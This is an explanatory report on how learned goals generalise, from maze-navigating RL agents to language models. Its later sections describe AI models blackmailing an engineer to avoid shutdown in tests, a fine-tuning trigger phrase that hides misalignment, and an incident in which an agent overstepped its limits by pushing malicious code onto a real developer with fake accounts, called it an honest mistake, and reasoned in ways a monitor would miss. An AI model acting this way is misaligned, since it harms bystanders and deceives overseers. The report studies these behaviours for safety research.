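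The agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates values, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was missing. The part that chooses actions had therefore learned a different proxy goal from the critic that trained it.

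Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could handle coins placed anywhere if the training coins were spread over the last fifth of the level.

### Why training leaves the goal undetermined

When every training level has the coin at the end, an agent that tries to reach the coin gets the same reward as one that tries to reach the end. More training on those levels therefore cannot separate the two goals. The single merged state in the three-by-three grid had the same weakness, because it worked only until the goal moved.

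The goal the agent learns then depends on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler to detect or that offer more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Agents can learn a proxy even if it matches the intended goal imperfectly. In one maze, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. The agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

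The researchers also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, so they seemed to follow colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that much of this result arose because shrinking the images for the network had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference and trained 100 new agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

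A computer image stores separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green values. An agent that relies on red has trouble seeing a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem, while one that relies on green can see the line without trouble. In a test on black backgrounds, agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for yellow gems over red lines.

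These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one of the agents that navigated well strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Why average reward can hide a proxy goal

Adding training levels where the two goals require different behaviour should help, but such levels may be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how rare they can be before training stops correcting the agent.

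A level is *proxy-distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall well short of the best possible true reward. It is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else, the level is proxy-distinguishing, because the mouse could go to the corner and stay there, earning nothing.

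Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training levels and in 90% of the levels the mouse meets later. We ignore discounting and compare two mice. *Regret* is how much less reward a mouse gets than the best possible policy would.

| | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in training | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average reward later | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Regret in the worst level | 0 | 1 |

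Perfect training would rule out the second mouse, which averages 0.99 rather than 1. Real training is imperfect, and if any policy within 0.01 of the best average is good enough, it can produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the permitted shortfall, some policy passes training and then pursues the proxy goal at the expense of the true one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on inductive bias.

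### Training on the levels with the most regret

The paper's remedy is to minimise the largest regret over all levels instead of maximising average reward. The agent trains against an adversary, a second program that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse keeps going to the corner, the adversary supplies more mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

The guarantee holds because average regret over any mix of levels cannot exceed the regret in the worst level. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within 0.01 of that, the agent's average regret is at most 0.01 in any new mix of the same levels. The mouse that goes to the corner has a worst-case regret of 1, so it does not meet this bound, however rare the revealing levels are.

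When an agent cannot tell which kind of level it is in, some regret may be unavoidable, as in ForkWorld with its swapped controls. The guarantee is then weaker, because training may not reduce regret in ordinary levels below the amount unavoidable in the worst ones.

Training on the levels with the lowest reward would not work, because some mazes have no path to the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in these mazes, so an adversary that minimises reward tends to choose them. In the cheese maze, such an adversary filled about 80% of its collection with impossible levels under most training conditions, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels. Choosing levels with high regret avoids this problem, because the best possible reward in an impossible maze is 0, so the regret is also 0.

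### How well the remedy worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. For ordinary training, they drew levels at random from a fixed mix, and they varied the share of distinguishing levels between runs. The last column shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
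|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

At lower shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills. The researchers had made the dish especially easy to learn by giving the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. Even so, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy goal in that maze.

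They then tried two methods that select levels by regret. PLR⊥ draws random levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also alters copies of these levels, for example by moving walls. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, both methods produced the intended behaviour with a share of 1%, and some versions did so with a smaller share.

ACCEL did best when a separate program solved each maze and calculated the regret exactly. It then produced largely correct behaviour in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But such a program is rarely available outside simple mazes. The more practical version estimated regret as the highest score achieved on the level so far, minus the agent's current average score.

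This estimate failed in the keys-and-chests maze. Suppose a level has three chests, and the agent now opens one every time but has never opened more there. Its true regret is two chests, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary has no reason to choose the level again. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, the adversary often could not find enough of them. When there were none, neither method could create any, because the researchers had limited ACCEL to changes that kept a level's type the same. A version without this limit did learn the intended goals. Some agents also still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

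Better estimates of regret would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls errors in these estimates a fundamental challenge for methods of this kind. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) show that the usual estimates miss the hardest levels, such as mazes where a locked door blocks the only route. Their new estimate finds more of these levels, and agents trained with it do better in unfamiliar mazes. They did not test whether it prevents goal misgeneralisation.

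The remedy also rests on two assumptions that better estimates would not remove. The designer must be able to generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, though they need not recognise these levels in advance, and the reward must be correct in those levels. A designer who never considered that the cheese might move could easily fail to generate them. The reward can also be incorrect, since written rewards are most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

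### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict from an agent's training which goals it will pursue, rather than trying to prevent wrong goals. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and 96 learned a second goal after the first. The main analysis uses these 108 agents. They trained another 190 with an irrelevant object in the maze, for a total of 298.

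Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair. Its training had not taught it how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check this, Brown and Young gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. An agent that preferred A to B and B to C therefore usually preferred A to C.

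Shape generally had more influence than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Crosses had the most influence and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Whether an agent prefers colour or shape therefore seems to depend on the images and the network.

Agents often kept their early goals after learning new ones. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. Early goals could also interfere with learning later ones. An agent that learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly, but crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the red cross by its colour, so it had less need to learn the shape.

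### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It assumes that an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the goal object has value v, the model predicts that an agent alone with it in a maze will reach it with probability

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The model then simulates training by adjusting the values, step by step, to increase

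p + τ · h(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is and is greatest when p is one half. This term stops the model from predicting perfect success. The best value for the goal object is 1/τ. Brown and Young's data gave τ = 0.698, so the best value is about 1.43 and the probability of reaching the goal is about 81%.

Each stage of training therefore moves the value of its goal object towards the same target. The model splits this change between the object's colour and shape according to how quickly the network learns each. In a simplified example, the target is 6, all values start at 0, and crosses have twice the weight of red or diamonds in this split.

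1. An agent trains on a red diamond. Red and diamond each rise to 3.
2. It then trains on a red cross, which is already worth 3 because it is red. The remaining 3 is divided so that red gains 1 and cross gains 2.

The table compares this agent with two others.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 2 | 4 |

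The first two agents finish their training on the same goal but would choose differently between a blue cross and a red ring. The first agent values the cross at 4 and the ring at 2, so it would go to the cross. The second agent's values are reversed, so it would go to the ring. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another.

### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 parameters, which have the same values for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured the error between its predicted probabilities and the agents' actual choices, and compared this error with those of simpler and more detailed alternatives. An error of 0 would be perfect.

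| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Give every outcome the same probability | 0.368 |
| Use only the last training goal | 0.204 |
| Use all the goals but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Fit separate scores to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last method needs to see each agent's choices first, so it serves only as a rough guide to how much room for improvement remains. In 87.71% of cases, again leaving out near-ties, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer. This fell to 79.03% in a stricter comparison that removed attempts where the agent reached neither object.

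Leaving the order of training out of the model made little difference to its average error, although order clearly affected some agents whose two goals shared a feature. Order mattered more in a harder test, in which Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and then predicted the choices of agents with two. The error was 0.185 for the full model and 0.202 for the model without training order.

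Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied a lot with the seed, so Brown and Young's results for individual agents may not be repeatable, but the averages over many agents are more reliable. All the agents also used the same type of network and learning algorithm.

### From mazes to large models

The causes of goal misgeneralisation also exist outside mazes. According to Langosco and colleagues, it requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Large models get extremely varied training, and complex tasks have many possible proxies. Developers also train these models in several stages. Brown and Young found that early goals can persist, which is a reason to examine the whole sequence and not only the last stage.

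The maze experiments are poor evidence of which goal a large model will learn. Even among simple maze agents, the preference for colour or shape depended on the setup. A maze agent starts with random weights and learns only from its observations and rewards. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people want, which could help it infer the intended goal but could also suggest other goals. Experiments on language models are needed to show how they behave after narrow training.

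The problem may carry over to large models more easily than the remedy does. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result, which a program can find for a small maze but nobody can calculate for most tasks people give language models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that more capable systems will also be better adversaries and find rare failures more easily, though they have not tested this on large models.

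Agents trained with different random seeds can also behave differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found their unusual agent by training 512 copies in a simplified maze, each of which took about 40 minutes of computing time. Training a frontier model that many times would be too expensive, so developers usually have only one version to study. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of that version's behaviour might not hold if the model were trained again with a different seed.

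## How far training carries over in language models, and what one incident shows

The examples used to train a language model usually fit both a narrow rule and a broad trait. A model that learns to refuse requests for stolen passwords might refuse only those, or it might become less willing to help with any crime. The examples alone don't determine which, just as CoinRun's training levels didn't determine whether agents would learn to go for the coin or the end of the level. Developers want only good behaviour to spread beyond the training examples, but experiments have found that bad behaviour sometimes spreads and good behaviour sometimes doesn't.

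### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave users dangerous advice. The researchers named this spread of bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

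On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The change therefore affected answers on many subjects, but most answers were still normal. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports rates of up to 50%.

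Several comparisons narrow down the cause:

- **Safe code.** Training on the same requests with secure code produced no misalignment.
- **Flawed code for a good reason.** If the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on it did not produce the effect either.
- **Harmful requests.** A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions.
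- **A trigger phrase.** If the training code was flawed only when a certain phrase appeared in the request, the model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never without it.

The second comparison is the most informative because the assistant's code is just as flawed, and the difference is whether writing it deceives the user. The trigger result shows that a model can limit a trait to certain prompts when its training data contain contrasting examples, and that a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase could miss the trait completely.

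### Is the broad lesson easier to learn?

One explanation is that the broad trait is easier for the network to learn than the narrow rule. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They trained models on bad medical advice, which had produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time in earlier work by some of the same researchers.

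They first had to show that a model could learn the narrow rule at all. They trained one on the bad medical advice and added a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects. It learned to give bad advice about medicine and ordinary answers elsewhere. They then compared this narrow solution with the broad one that training produces without the penalty:

1. For a change to the network of a given size, the broad solution fitted the training data better.
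2. Random disturbances to the network damaged the narrow solution more.
3. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back towards the broad solution.

This is good evidence for the explanation, at least for these models and this kind of data, but it doesn't explain why the broad change is easier to learn. The same paper found that pushing the network in the broad direction changed its predictions of ordinary text more than pushing it in the narrow direction did. This suggests that the initial training on huge amounts of text had already made the broad direction important.

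*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. A model that already represents such characters could fit flawed code in its training data by becoming more like one of them, without learning a special rule about code. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

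### Training that teaches good behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that good examples often don't spread as readily as bad ones, which suggests that broad lessons are not always easier to learn. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour over three such tests, after different kinds of additional training.

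| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also giving ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed an AI declining an opportunity very similar to those in the test. Adding the reasons for the decision worked much better.

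Training on cases like the test also reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, even though in its training the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. A developer who trains on cases like the test can therefore end up with a model that looks safer but whose misbehaviour is harder to detect.

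However, the advice data differed from the other data in how it was produced as well as in subject. In the last step, a Claude model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Making the examples less similar to the test was evidently not enough, and the quality of the reasoning in them seems to account for most of the improvement.

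Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet training on a large collection of both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers think the original misbehaviour came from a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools, but in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chat examples made behaviour on the tests improve somewhat faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Good behaviour had become partly tied to the chat format and the name Claude, neither of which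 should have mattered.

These experiments used small and medium-sized models that are now old. Anthropic has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it changed other parts of the training at the same time, so the progress of those models doesn't show how much the methods helped. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful in December 2026. He wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

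The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt failed in exactly this way, and they found the advice data only after trying many alternatives. Their success shows that good behaviour can carry over a long way, but Lindsey's assessment suggests developers can't count on it.

### An attack on a real software project

An incident in July 2026 shows how a model's behaviour in a long task can differ from its answers in conversation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards that normally block such activity were off. In 9 of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned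 actions that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst case, the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then looked for software that the target network might use, and chose a project whose developer had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake and tried to put the code back. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found no actual harm.

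During the attack, the agent's reasoning described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests that the agent may have innocently assumed everything it encountered was part of the exercise, a simplification that suits most security exercises but was false here. If so, evidence that the developer was real should have stopped the agent.

### Replaying the attack

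Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for the institute. Long-running agents periodically replace their full history with a summary, and the researchers used this to rerun the incident with different information:

1. They took a summary from the moment before the agent submitted the malicious code, and removed misleading words such as "persona".
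2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real, unrelated person and that the agent was on the real internet.
3. They let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

When the researchers added about four of the 16 statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

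A simple mistake about the facts cannot explain these results, because the agent had the facts in its summary and the model could draw the right conclusion from them when asked. The agent may still have discounted them during the task, since in some runs it reasoned that the developer was simulated even after the corrections. The "exercise" explanation therefore remains possible only in a weaker form, in which the agent keeps its simplification despite clear evidence against it.

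Järviniemi and colleagues think that the agent engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it finish the task. When they asked models whether the developer was real, they found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers, and Mythos 5 used them most. One was the circular argument that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so this person must be part of the exercise. Another was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant suggested the project was bait, although many human programmers have such files. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction.

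In many other runs, the reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people or systems. Across the models that attacked, the share of attacks in which it did ranged from 11% to 57%. This suggests a gap like the one between chat and tool use in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. Training may have taught Mythos 5 to judge the harm correctly when answering a question, but not to act on that judgement during a long and difficult task. The tests of world models similarly showed that a network can contain information it doesn't use. The institute could not properly test this explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour because it had no access to the details of the model's training.

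The explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than the 16 facts. The agent may have learned to follow stated limits more reliably than to work out for itself that it should not harm bystanders. That would be a narrower lesson than its developers wanted, but the evidence for this explanation is weak because it comes from one comparison on one transcript.

The replays have other limits. They begin when the agent is already about to attack, so they reveal little about how often agents reach that point. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They also put the corrections in the agent's summary, whereas a real operator would usually put them in the instructions, where they might influence the agent more. The replays were also simulations, so any agent that suspected it was in one was correct.

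A mistaken belief is more understandable in some earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated separately. In those incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### Beyond a single incident

The incident alone doesn't show how common such attacks are, or whether other models would carry them out. To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and going through an unrelated party was a tempting way to gain access. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

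| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
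| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The incident was therefore not specific to one run or one company's training. But these rates come from scenarios designed to resemble it, with the usual safeguards off, so they are not estimates for ordinary use. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model might overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning contained the correct claim that the results of its actions were made up.

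The incident is a strong argument against dismissing bad behaviour in a test just because the model called the test a simulation, since Mythos 5 also claimed that a real person was simulated. Such reasoning can also mislead systems that monitor for misconduct. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model described them as harmless in its reasoning.

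Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and far more often in the newer models' reasoning. If recognition explains the improvement, their good behaviour may also be narrow and not extend to situations that don't look like tests. Deciding between the two explanations will require tests that the newer models cannot recognise.
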